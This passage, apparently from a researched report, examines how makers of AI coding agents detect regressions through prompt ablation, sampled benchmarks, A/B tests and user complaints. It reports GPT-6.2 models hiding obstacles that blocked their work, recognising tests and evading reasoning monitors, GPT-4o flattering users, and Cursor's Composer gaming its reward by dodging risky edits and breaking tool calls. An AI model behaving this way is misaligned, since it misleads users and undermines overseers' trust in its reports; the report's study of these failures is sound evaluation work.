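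The number of attempts needed grows with the length of the prompt. Detecting a 3-point difference takes 2,000 attempts per version, so testing each line of a 100-line prompt takes about 202,000. At the 5% significance level, about five harmless lines will also look significant by chance.

Testers can run far fewer attempts by removing a random half of the prompt's lines before each one, rather than testing each line separately. Each line is then present in about half the attempts, so 4,000 attempts measure every line about as precisely as a separate test would measure one. However, most of these prompts are very different from the one customers get.

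Instructions can also interact. Suppose one limits the length of replies and another tells the agent not to explain its plan. The invented pass rates below show how their effects could combine.

| | Neither line | Length limit only | No-plan line only | Both lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lines do harm only together | 60% | 60% | 60% | 57% |
| Either line does all the harm | 60% | 57% | 57% | 57% |

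In the top row, a developer who tests the old prompt with only one of the two lines added will find nothing wrong. Removing one line from the finished prompt reveals the problem, because the score rises from 57% to 60%. In the bottom row, removing one line changes nothing because the other still lowers the score, so a team that tests only single removals would conclude that both lines are harmless.

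To find such cases, the team has to test lines in combination, and 100 lines make 4,950 pairs. Measuring how two lines interact takes about four times as many attempts as measuring one line's effect with the same precision. It is more practical to test groups of related lines, such as all those about communication, and split a group only if removing it changes the score.

Ablation can also make a useful line look pointless. An instruction not to delete the user's home folder will have no measurable effect in a test suite where the agent never comes close to deleting it. Before removing a line that seems to do nothing, developers should find out why somebody added it.

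### Estimating the full score from part of a test

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies a way to test an agent repeatedly without running its full benchmark each time. The agent, used at Meta, answers questions about data and has tens of thousands of monthly users. Its benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. The study used 287 earlier runs to learn how hard each question was, then tried to estimate the full scores of 287 later runs from only some of the answers.

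With 200 questions, the best method had an average error of 1.03 percentage points. It is adaptive, so it picks each question based on the answers so far. A fixed set that covered the range of difficulty had an error of 1.40 points, and a random selection had an error of 1.79. Meta adopted fixed sets because they are simpler to run and developers can see which individual answers changed between versions.

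The savings are real, but they may make regressions harder to detect. If the errors are normally distributed, an average error of 1.03 points in each of two runs can make versions with identical true scores appear to differ by up to about 3.6 points. Some of that error may cancel out when both versions answer the same questions.

Another method tested skipped questions whose outcomes had hardly changed in recent runs and reused the old results. It was less accurate than the alternatives, and it is a bad idea for a regression suite, which exists to check whether the agent still passes what it used to pass. The adaptive method has a milder version of the same weakness, because it favors questions with uncertain outcomes and predicts the others from the agent's general ability. If an update broke a tool that only the skipped questions needed, the estimate would stay high.

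She and Lin acknowledge that they didn't measure missed regressions, false alarms, or how often a partial run would lead to a different release decision. They could measure these with their existing data by checking how often the partial score falls below a threshold when the full score does. They also recommend recalibrating after any major change to the model, prompts or tools, which is when a team most needs to know whether the product has got worse. Recalibration may be quick, though, since with 200 questions, calibrating on 14 runs from a single day worked about as well as using four weeks of data.

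### A decline that a checklist missed

The detailed checklists behind many product tests can miss a large decline. The clearest evidence comes from outside coding, from a voice-and-video agent called Zara that conducts job interviews for the recruiting company micro1. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied how human reviewers scored Zara's recorded interviews. The reviewers used a checklist with nine groups of items, such as delays, interruptions and coherence, and also rated their overall impression from 1 to 10.

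In May and June 2026, the average impression score on a channel for testing unreleased versions fell from 8.5 to 3.9. The checklist scores changed much less. Coherence fell from 1.00 to 0.87, and every other group stayed at 0.92 or higher. One reviewer scored nearly all of the recordings, so a change of reviewer doesn't explain the fall. Impressions of the released product stayed flat over the same weeks, which suggests that the reviewer hadn't become stricter. The checklist probably didn't cover whatever had gone wrong.

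The bad version never reached customers, but Zhang and Esposito don't credit the reviews, because no record shows that engineers acted on them. They recommend that a technical form keep one question about the reviewer's overall impression. A coding agent's test suite could include a similar step, in which somebody reads a few sessions and gives each a single score before looking at the separate results.

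Such scores can be compared over time only if the reviewers score alike. Two of micro1's reviewers differed by 0.79 standard deviations when they scored the same batches of interviews. After the stricter one joined, the raw scores did not improve, although the agent's adjusted scores were rising by about 0.1 standard deviations a month. The reviewers disagreed most about matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and hardly at all about events such as frozen video. Zhang and Esposito also count a new version of an AI judge as a new reviewer, so a team that upgrades its judge should have both versions score the same sessions for a while.

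Zara's scores also changed without a release. The largest such shift came in late May, seven weeks after the last update to the live product. An unrecorded change in settings, a silent model update or a different mix of candidates could have caused it. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without testing, micro1 could have missed a change as large as the one its biggest release caused, though the plausible range is 1 to 21 weeks. A company that tests a product only before each release could miss such changes, so it should also test on a schedule.

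### Obstacles that GPT-6.2 didn't mention

A targeted test can catch a regression in how an agent communicates. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The new models also took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

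Resolve rate can't measure whether an agent admits that a problem stopped it from finishing a task. If a missing file makes the task impossible, the agent fails either way, but the user is much worse off if it keeps quiet. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate page on "Blocker Deception."

OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, without waiting for a new model. Developers who use the models in another harness have to write similar instructions themselves. OpenAI released the models despite the finding, but it can also use such tests to block a release. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use.

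The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing that it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). This is a problem for all such tests because if a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its omission rate will be higher with real users than the measured rate.

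The new models did worse on omissions than their predecessor even though Astra was more likely to recognize a test, so the regression is probably real and may be larger than it looked. The benefit of the Codex instructions is less certain, because telling a model to report obstacles could also help it guess what the test is about. OpenAI could check this by counting unmentioned obstacles in real Codex sessions with and without the instructions.

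OpenAI's tests also didn't prevent complaints about how the models work with people. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers described unproductive loops, tasks declared finished too soon, and confusing replies. OpenAI believes some of these testers hadn't seen last-minute improvements. Still, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the launch that the company had more work to do to make the models "nice to work with".

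AgentLens checks for loops and premature completion, so running GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra through it could show whether the new model is worse. The result would depend on a judge model, however, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, has the impression that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. People would therefore need to score some of the same sessions without knowing which model produced them.

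## Do measurements of live use catch what tests miss?

Live measurement can catch regressions that offline tests miss, and GitHub has published one such case. But it works best when a fault quickly changes what many people do, and many of the documented faults in Claude Code and Codex affected only a small share of sessions.

### How companies measure live use

The simplest method is a gradual rollout, such as Anthropic's canary releases. This limits the harm from a bad release. But if errors rise on a Monday morning, the cause could be the new version or just the Monday traffic. An A/B test distinguishes these causes by randomly assigning users to the old and new versions and running both at the same time.

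Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes the design in detail. The paper covers the edits Copilot suggests while a developer types, not the agent, but the method is the same. The team divides a small random share of VS Code users equally between the versions. It decides in advance which metrics the change should improve and which "guardrail" metrics must not get worse. Most tests run for at least seven days, to even out differences between days of the week.

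Retention, the share of users who come back within a set time, is a rough measure of quality because people leave for many reasons. The share of generated code that users keep measures the quality of the work more directly. Cursor tracks this share for its agent. Microsoft counts the characters from inline suggestions that a user accepted and hasn't reverted after 30 seconds and after five minutes.

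Token use and the cache hit rate reveal wasted work. *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot* (Caldwell and U, 2026) reports a cache hit rate of about 94% for Anthropic's models in VS Code. A sudden fall in that rate would suggest that an update had started changing the beginning of the prompt, even if the agent's code was as good as before.

A company can also run evaluations on the production servers its customers use, by sending them tasks with known answers. Anthropic promised to do this continuously after its routing error of August 2025. According to Tibo, the Codex team's evaluations on production systems were sensitive enough to confirm that version 0.45 used about 10% fewer tokens with no loss of performance. These evaluations can expose a serving fault without anyone reading a customer's conversation, but like any offline suite, they miss problems that their tasks don't cover.

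### Where offline and live results disagreed

The clearest example of live use revealing a problem that tests missed comes from Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the command line. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* describes how engineers had Copilot shorten its own instructions for launching subagents. Copilot cut them by about half, and the new version passed the offline tests. In the first live experiment, however, subagents that could have worked in parallel ran one after another, because Copilot's rewrite had turned cautious advice about parallel work into a strict rule.

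GitHub stopped the experiment and wrote an offline test for the problem before changing the prompt again. The engineers then replaced the rule with one sentence: "Independent agents can run in parallel; consider side effects." The revised prompt passed the new test and the old ones.

It's unclear whether a metric or a complaint revealed the fault. GitHub credits the online experiment but also mentions "the behavior users had exposed", and it doesn't say how long the experiment had been running. Either way, a small group of customers ran into the problem before the rest did.

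Offline tests can also catch regressions before release. GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* describes an attempt to give the company's code reviewer the same search tools as Copilot CLI. Offline benchmarks showed higher costs and fewer useful comments, so engineers rewrote the tools' instructions before release. In production, the revised reviewer cost about 20% less than the old one, with no loss of quality that would have blocked the release. When GitHub tried similarly focused instructions in Copilot CLI, a live experiment showed that they raised costs, and the company dropped them.

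| Change | Offline result | Live result |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI: shorter subagent instructions, first version | No regression found | Parallel work became sequential |
| Copilot code review: shared search tools | Higher cost, fewer useful comments | Released only after a fix, then about 20% cheaper |
| Copilot CLI: no line numbers in files the agent reads | About 5% lower model cost | About 3% lower daily model cost per user |
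| Copilot in VS Code: choosing likely tools in advance | Right tool available 94.5% of the time, up from 69.0% | Right tool ready for 72% of calls, compared with 19% |
| Cursor: semantic search | 12.5% higher accuracy on average | 0.3% more code kept |

GitHub's live figures for choosing tools in advance come from comparing users of VS Code's preview edition, who had the new method, with users of the ordinary edition, who had the old one. The two groups probably work differently, so the new method may not explain the whole difference in the figures.

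Cursor's test is especially useful because it amounts to a deliberate regression. Semantic search finds code by its meaning, so a developer can ask where a program handles logins without knowing the function's name. *Improving agent with semantic search* (Heule, Jia and Jain) describes an A/B test in which one group's agent had the tool and the other's didn't. Removing the tool reduced the amount of code that users kept by about 0.3% overall and by 2.6% in projects with at least 1,000 files. It also increased dissatisfied follow-up requests by 2.2%. The effects were small because many requests don't need a search.

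A bug that silently disabled the tool would therefore be hard to see in the overall figures. If 10% of requests normally lead to a dissatisfied reply, a relative rise of 2.2% would bring that to 10.22%, and detecting the difference would take about 290,000 requests in each group. A company the size of Cursor can collect that many, but a small one may not be able to.

Whether offline scores predict live ones can also depend on the metric. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) ranks code review tools by what developers did with the tools' comments on more than 500,000 pull requests, and separately by experts' judgments on 50. The two rankings agreed fairly well on precision, the share of a tool's comments that were worthwhile, with a correlation of 0.69. There was almost no correlation (−0.05) on F1, which also penalizes a tool for the problems it misses. Live data shows little about what a tool missed,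 because developers can only react to the comments they get.

### The Codex model of user retention

The Codex team trained statistical models on hourly retention in October 2025. The inputs included the software version, time of day, type of hardware, language model, operating system, group of servers and user's plan. If users on one type of hardware left sooner than the other inputs would predict, that hardware might be at fault.

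Tibo reports only one result, the modest support for removing older hardware, and doesn't define hourly retention or say how large the effect was.

The correlation alone would have been a poor reason to remove the machines. Older hardware may be slower, so users could have left because of the wait even if the answers were just as good. The machines may also have handled a different mix of work. The team can adjust for a user's plan and the time of day, which it recorded, but not for how hard each task was.

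A better agent could also have lower hourly retention, because someone whose bug is fixed at the first attempt has no reason to come back within the hour. And a search through many versions, server groups and types of machine will produce some false alarms by chance.

Running the same evaluation on every type of hardware avoids most of these problems, because each machine gets the same tasks and the score depends on the answers. The retention data added weak evidence that the slight loss was large enough for users to notice. But the team had planned the hardware evaluations at the start of the investigation, so this isn't a clear case of live data catching what tests missed. A stronger live test would have sent requests to old and new machines at random and compared what users did next.

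The retention model also seems to have missed Codex's deletion of environment variables, which began on October 1. The model included the program's version and the operating system, but Tibo mentions no sign of a problem with version 0.43.0. Probably too few users depended on those variables to affect the average.

### How a rare fault disappears in the average

Suppose a product has a million sessions a day, and a random 1% of them get a new version. The new version has a bug that affects only sessions left idle for more than an hour, which are 1% of the total. The bug raises the rate of dissatisfied replies in those sessions from 10% to 20%, but the rate across all sessions with the new version rises only to 10.1%. The company would need about 710,000 sessions with the new version to detect this increase, which would take 71 days.

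Engineers who compare only idle sessions need about 125 of them, which takes two days. But they first have to think of grouping sessions by idle time. Cursor's semantic search test shows the same effect, with a difference almost nine times as large in big projects as overall.

Some technical metrics can reveal a problem with much less data than users' reactions can. Suppose the same bug lowers the cache hit rate by 50 points in the affected sessions, and the rate normally varies between sessions with a standard deviation of 15 points. The company could then detect the drop in the overall average in less than a day, from fewer than 8,000 sessions. Claude Code's discarded-reasoning bug did prevent the server from reusing its cached work, so Anthropic might have found it sooner by watching this metric. An alarm on the metric would have revealed the extra cost, but an engineer would still have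 had to discover that Claude was losing its reasoning.

Whether live measurements reveal a bug also depends on how a team groups its data. Caldwell and U break down cache hits by the time since the previous request. This suited their experiment, in which OpenAI's servers kept cached work for up to 24 hours. After pauses of 40 to 60 minutes, GPT-5.4's hit rate rose to about ten times its earlier level. The same breakdown could have hidden the Claude Code bug, because most of the unexpected misses would have come on quick follow-up turns. Anthropic would have had to group sessions by whether they had ever been idle for an hour.

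Even common actions can vary too much for a week-long test to measure a change precisely. When Microsoft combined two of Copilot's three models for inline suggestions, users dismissed 16% more suggestions, with a margin of error of ±19.1%. The true change could have been anything from a 3% fall to a 35% rise. Microsoft shipped the combined model. The paper accurately reports no statistically significant regression, and warns that such a result doesn't prove the versions are equal.

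The method did catch a large regression in the next phase. When the team removed the remaining completion model without retraining the combined one, users accepted 22% fewer suggestions, a drop well outside the ±11% margin of error.

### When a metric rewards worse work

GitHub originally optimized Copilot's code completions for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this can favor many short, simple suggestions, which are easy to accept but save little work. The company added other measures, including how many accepted characters users keep.

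Engagement has a similar weakness because it also depends on speed. When the VS Code team switched to a faster type of connection to OpenAI's models, the number of active users rose by 1.27% with one model and 2.17% with another, though the models themselves hadn't changed. A change that shortened waits but slightly lowered quality could therefore leave engagement unchanged or raise it. Anthropic made that kind of change in March 2026 when it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, and it hasn't published the effect on engagement.

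An agent can also score well by avoiding difficult work. Cursor trains its own model, Composer, partly on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Edits would have become much rarer if the team hadn't noticed and changed the reward. Earlier, Composer had learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because training discarded examples with broken calls.

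A harness update could cause a similar problem without any training. An agent that attempts only easy edits will have more of its code kept, so a team that measures the share of kept code should also count edits and completed requests. Jain says Cursor looks for consistent movement across several metrics instead of relying on one. In one test of a newly trained Composer, users kept 2.28% more edits, sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies and waited 10.3% less. Together, these results are better evidence than any one of them, though the shorter waits alone may have made users happier.

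The best-documented case of users preferring a worse version comes from a chat product. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of users' positive signals. By its own dates, the company began to withdraw the update three days after launch. It had no release test for excessive agreement, and the A/B test measured approval, which the fault increased.

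Microsoft had a similar experience with inline suggestions. In one round of experiments, two candidate models met its standards in both offline and A/B tests, but internal testers then found problems that those tests had missed. The models made suggestions too often, put new lines in the wrong place and duplicated code. Microsoft wrote 19 test cases for such failures and now uses them to screen later candidates.

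Users may also react too late for a short experiment to detect. A developer who finds that the agent has become forgetful may write longer instructions, doing more of the work to keep the results good. Subscribers who have paid for the month may stay until it ends, and badly organized code can remain in a project for months before it causes trouble. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks and return to the user only every few hours, though each reaction will then concern a finished piece of work.

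### Overlapping experiments and private conversations

Large companies run many experiments at once, and one experiment can hide a fault in another. In spring 2026, a display change hid Claude Code's idle-session bug in most command-line sessions. An A/B test of the faulty change would have shown less harm in those sessions than in the others. A company can reduce this risk by keeping a small group of users out of all experiments, and by checking whether a change has the same effect inside and outside each other experiment.

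Experiments also make users' reports harder to interpret, since two people running the same version may have different settings. In August 2026, a user alleged that some Claude Code customers were part of a test of lower effort levels. If that was true, those customers could have seen a real decline while the product stayed the same for everyone else.

Privacy rules make it harder to find the cause once a metric has moved. Anthropic met this problem during the August 2025 faults, because its rules restrict access to users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback. Zed, which makes another code editor, collects even less. Its *Agent Metrics* covers response times, failed turns and lines of code but excludes prompts and the code itself. Zed acknowledges that its counts of sessions and turns don't measure the quality of the outcome, and that a shorter session might produce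 better code.

These limits protect customers, and companies can work within them by asking users to submit the conversations in which something went wrong, or by trying to reproduce the problem with their own tasks on the production servers. Automatic classification, such as Cursor's use of a model to judge whether a user's reply sounds dissatisfied, can give engineers totals without showing them the text. However, a model still has to read private messages, and the totals seldom explain what went wrong.

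### Which alarm came first?

None of these companies has published a full timeline showing when a fault reached users and when offline tests, live metrics and complaints each first pointed to it. Anthropic could produce one for the bug that discarded reasoning by checking its stored cache data for March 26 to April 10, 2026. It could also check whether retention or satisfaction shifted after it lowered reasoning effort and before complaints led it to reverse that change on April 7.

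The comparison would also have to count false alarms. With hindsight, an engineer can usually find some metric that moved during a bad week. The company should set its alarm thresholds before looking at the data, and report how often those alarms would have gone off in weeks with no known fault.

Meta's *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) compared offline predictions with live results for 489 pairs of chat assistant versions from 27 experiments. The researchers then applied their prediction method, unchanged, to 113 pairs from eight later experiments. It reached an F1 score of 81.1%, where 100% would mean that it found every significant change in engagement and raised no false alarms. The simpler score it was built on had an F1 of 34.3% and predicted the wrong direction 31 times, while the full method never did.

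Meta computed the predictions before each experiment, but the researchers chose their analysis after seeing the results, and they measured engagement rather than the quality of the work. A similar study of coding agents would predict confirmed faults. It would also need to include many small harness changes, because Li and colleagues found their predictions less accurate when the two versions being compared used models of similar ability, as the versions before and after a harness update normally do.

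## How reliable are users' reports that a product has got worse?

In most of the documented cases, users complained before the makers found a cause, often weeks before. But Anthropic acknowledged in both its September 2025 and April 2026 postmortems that it couldn't at first tell these complaints from the ones it always gets. A product with millions of users produces bad sessions every day, and people seldom write in about the good ones.

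Users seem better at noticing that something has gone wrong than at judging how much worse the product is, or why. The best-documented complaint about a coding agent is an example.

### The analysis of 6,852 sessions

Stella Laurenzo of AMD filed that complaint in April 2026, using logs from Ben Vanik. Vanik posted the full analysis as benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. Claude wrote the text. The analysis covers 6,852 session files from four projects between January 30 and April 1, with 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning, which Anthropic calls thinking.

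The main measure is how many files Claude read per edit. Editing a file without reading it first can break the surrounding code. In some of Vanik's sessions, for example, Claude inserted new code between a function and the comment that described it.

| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | Edits to a file not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
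| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| March 8 to 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

The analysis also tries to estimate how much Claude was reasoning. Claude Code hid the reasoning in 1.5% of blocks on March 5 and in all of them by March 12. Each block still carried a signature, a string of characters that gets longer as the reasoning does. In 7,146 blocks where Vanik had both the reasoning and the signature, their lengths had a correlation of 0.971, so the signature gives a good estimate of the length of hidden reasoning, provided that its format didn't change. By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March. After March 12 it was about 600.

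In Vanik's own figures, most of the fall in reasoning and in reading came before March 5, and the estimated length of the reasoning didn't fall any further once Claude Code hid it. This contradicts Vanik's claim that hiding the reasoning "correlates precisely" with the loss of quality. Vanik also claims that Anthropic hid the reasoning to conceal an earlier cut. That fits the dates better, but a claim about motive can't be tested with logs on a customer's computer.

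The analysis also draws on a script that Vanik wrote to catch Claude stopping too early. The script searches Claude's last message for phrases such as "should I continue" and "known limitation", and forces Claude to keep working if it finds one. The analysis reports 173 such catches after March 8 and none before. However, Vanik added each phrase after a specific incident, so the list matches Claude's behavior in the period when Vanik compiled it. The reported total is also inconsistent with its breakdowns, which add up to 149 by category and 176 by day.

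### Cherny's replies and the postmortem

Boris Cherny, posting as bcherny, first replied that the hiding changed only the display and that the missing text had probably influenced the analysis. The warning is fair, but the estimate from signatures doesn't depend on the text.

Cherny didn't dispute that reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February, and named two changes that could have contributed. On February 9, Opus 4.6 arrived with "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to reason on each turn. In early March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort. Only the first change came early enough to explain the fall.

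Better evidence came a few hours later. Cherny had asked one dissatisfied user for the IDs of some bad sessions, a different user posted several, and Cherny reported on five of them. The company's records showed high effort on every request, which ruled out the lower default as the cause. Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number or a list of software packages, and had been correct on turns with long reasoning. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was allowing too little reasoning on some turns, and suggested switching it off.

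The user who posted the IDs tried this and soon reported more bad sessions, but someone else said it made a huge difference. Five sessions that a user picked because they went wrong can't settle the matter. Claude may also have answered many easy turns correctly without reasoning, and Cherny didn't say how many.

Anthropic's postmortem of April 23 doesn't list adaptive thinking among its three causes, and the causes it does list explain little of what Vanik measured. The logs end before the word limit took effect and cover only a week of the idle-session bug. Anthropic lowered the default effort after most of the decline had happened. In the discussion that bcherny joined, the analysis's author also reported using maximum effort, which a change to the default wouldn't have affected.

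The complaint was therefore right that Claude Code had got worse in March and that less reasoning was part of the problem for many customers. Its claim of secret rationing is still unsupported, and nobody has publicly explained what changed in Vanik's sessions in February. A display change suppressed the idle-session bug, and if this was the change Vanik blamed, it protected users from that bug.

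### What one user's logs can't show

Vanik's work changed at the same time as Claude did. In February, Vanik ran one to three sessions at once on two parts of a single project. In early March, that grew to more than five or ten sessions across ten projects. An agent starting a new project has less existing code to read, and a person supervising ten agents may interrupt them for different reasons than someone watching one. The analysis mentions this expansion but can offer only a guess at how much of the change in Claude's behavior it caused.

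The baseline period also contained only about 1,160 edits, compared with more than 14,000 in each of the next two periods. Claude read 21.8 files per edit in the first few days and 6.3 in the following week, a 71% drop before adaptive thinking arrived, so the ratio evidently depends a lot on the task.

Some of the analysis's most striking figures can't be right. It reports 1,498 requests to the model in February and 119,341 in March, an 80-fold rise that it attributes partly to Claude's repeated mistakes. But Vanik typed 5,608 prompts in February, and each prompt needs at least one request. Most of February's requests must be missing from the data, which invalidates both the comparison and the estimate that the cost rose from $345 to $42,121.

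The evidence for rationing by server load is similarly weak. According to the analysis, the highest hourly median for signature length was 2.6 times the lowest before the hiding began and 8.8 times the lowest afterwards. The rise to 8.8 comes from an hour with only 13 blocks of reasoning. Without that hour and another with 50 blocks, the later ratio is also about 2.6.

The remaining evidence is a large, lasting fall in reading per edit in one person's work, starting in mid-February. That was a good reason for Anthropic to investigate, but not enough to identify the cause. Claude may not have been the best analyst either. Vanik had told it what to look for, or at least had strong views about the answer, and the report ends with a request from Claude to have its ability to think restored.

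### Can developers judge their own tools?

There is good evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial run for METR with 16 developers and 246 real tasks. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed their tasks in advance, and the researchers randomly decided for each one whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

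Before starting, the developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had shortened them by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38% respectively, so the developers weren't unusual in overestimating the benefit. METR (2025) considered the conclusion that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" much more robust than the conclusion that AI slows developers down.

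AI may no longer slow developers down. A follow-up by METR (2026) began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI, so the study probably underestimates the benefit of AI.

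The 2025 trial doesn't prove that complaints about a regression mean little, because the developers in it were making a different comparison. They misjudged how much time they saved compared with having no AI, while a user who reports a regression is comparing two versions of the same tool.

Developers can badly misjudge how much an agent helps them and still notice when it gets worse. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 minutes with it, but the developer believes it took 80. If an update slows the agent so that the task takes 131 minutes, a developer with the same bias will believe it took 88. Both the real and the perceived time have risen by 10%, so the bias doesn't distort the comparison as long as it stays the same.

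Users' opinion of a product may change even if the product doesn't. A new tool may impress people at first, and then the effect wears off. They may also give it harder work, or read other people's complaints and start looking for faults. The trial didn't ask anyone to compare two versions, so it can't show how large these effects are.

In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. This increase is consistent with METR's belief that the tools now help more. But anyone who had only heard that AI was improving would also have reported an increase, and METR found reasons to think that the highest estimates were exaggerated.

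Even a user with a perfect memory sees too few tasks to notice a mild decline. They would need to score about 50 tasks with each version to reliably detect even a drop in the success rate from 80% to 55%. A user therefore can't really know that Claude is 10% worse this week, but they can report a specific failure they saw, such as the agent forgetting an instruction from two messages ago, and attach the session.

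### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

A similar argument happened in 2023, when many users believed that GPT-4, then the best model in ChatGPT, had got worse. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June versions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of its answers that ran as written and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%. Many people took the study as proof that the users were right.

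Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study showed a change in behavior, not a loss of capability. A model gets its capabilities mainly from its initial training, which is too expensive to repeat. Companies regularly fine-tune it afterward, and this affects which of those capabilities it displays.

They also found a flaw in the test. The original version of the study asked only about prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would get a perfect score. When they tried 500 numbers that weren't prime, the March version still nearly always answered "prime", while the June version nearly always answered "not prime". They thought both versions were guessing.

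Chen and colleagues then added 500 non-prime numbers to their own test, and the drop remained. The two results are compatible because the tests used different numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes with no factor below 30, which are hard to recognize as non-prime, while Chen and colleagues drew from all non-prime numbers in a range where about 95% have a factor below 30. The March version could identify 16,450 as non-prime because it ends in zero. The June version skipped the step-by-step reasoning requested in the prompt and answered "not prime" almost every time.

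The programming result more clearly reflected a change in behavior. The June version put formatting marks around its code, so the automatic grader couldn't run it. With the extra text removed, its success rate was 70%, compared with 52% for the March version. GPT-4 had become better at these problems, but a program that ran its answers directly would have stopped working.

Narayanan and Kapoor didn't conclude that users were imagining things. They pointed out that a change in behavior can break a workflow that took a lot of effort to develop, and that hearing the capability still exists is little comfort. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that OpenAI admitted performance on some tasks might have got worse while most metrics improved. For a coding agent, a harmful change in behavior is a regression even if the model could still do the work with a different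 prompt.

Simon Willison took different views of the two disputes, which shows why each wave of complaints needs its own investigation. In July 2023, Willison (2023) thought it more likely that people were noticing GPT-4's flaws as the novelty wore off. After Anthropic's postmortem in April 2026, Willison (2026) wrote that the complaints about Claude Code were "grounded in real problems".

### What makes a report useful

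A long thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5 & 5.1 (and 5.2) Codex quality degrading over last month*, contains many sincere complaints that an engineer could do little with. Its participants discuss several models and mostly describe impressions, such as vague answers or ignored instructions. One user reports a specific failure, that the agent wiped a database, but gives no session ID. The same user admitted to not having been systematic, and got much more consistent results after settling on one model and a standard opening prompt. Since the model, the settings and the prompt all changed, it's unclear which of them helped.

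Four details make a report much more useful:

- **A session or feedback ID** gives engineers access to information that the user can't see. Cherny needed the IDs to check the effort setting and the amount of reasoning. In October 2025, the Codex team used them to trace a conversation to the machine that had produced it, as Tibo describes.
- **The version and the date** let the company compare the report with its record of changes, including changes on its servers.
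- **The settings** rule out some explanations. They include the model, the reasoning effort and any tools the user has connected.
- **A reproducible example** consists of the starting files, the prompt and a description of what went wrong. Ideally the user runs it several times on an old version and a new one. If it succeeds ten times out of ten on the old version and five out of ten on the new, the chance of a gap that large between equally good versions is about 3%.

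These details don't remove the bias in who complains. A company also needs to know how many people used each version, since twice as many users will send about twice as many complaints. Making it easier to report problems can also raise the count. The Codex team handled 100 or more reports a day after improving its feedback command, but that number can't show whether Codex was worse than the month before, when reporting was harder. Complaints per active user, collected in the same way for each version, would be a better sign of a regression.

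A useful report can also come from one person. johnzfitch showed with a reproducible example that Codex was deleting environment variables, although not many users had complained. Most affected users presumably saw only a slow program and had no reason to suspect Codex.

### What would settle the question

The most direct test of users' judgment would be a blind comparison of pinned versions, which the company keeps unchanged. Developers would do their normal work, and the software would randomly choose the old or new version for each session without telling them. After a session with each, they would say which was better. Some comparisons would use the same version twice, to show how often developers report a difference that doesn't exist.

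In a blind comparison of Claude Code at high and medium effort, users who can't tell the two versions apart will choose high effort half the time. If users choose high effort 60% of the time, about 200 comparisons would be enough to detect the preference reliably. The difference in waiting time could reveal which version is which, so the software would have to delay the faster one. Anthropic would also have to keep the settings on its servers fixed, which outsiders can't do. Detecting faults that appear only after an idle hour or in long sessions would require a longer trial.

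The other missing evidence is a full count of waves of complaints, including those that ended with no fault found. The known cases aren't a fair sample, because companies are more likely to publish a postmortem when they have found a fault.

| Complaints | What the maker reported | Does it explain the complaints? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | No deliberate decline, but some tasks may have got worse | Partly; researchers confirmed changes in behavior |
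| Claude, August and September 2025 | Three serving faults | Largely; complaints jumped on the day the routing error spread |
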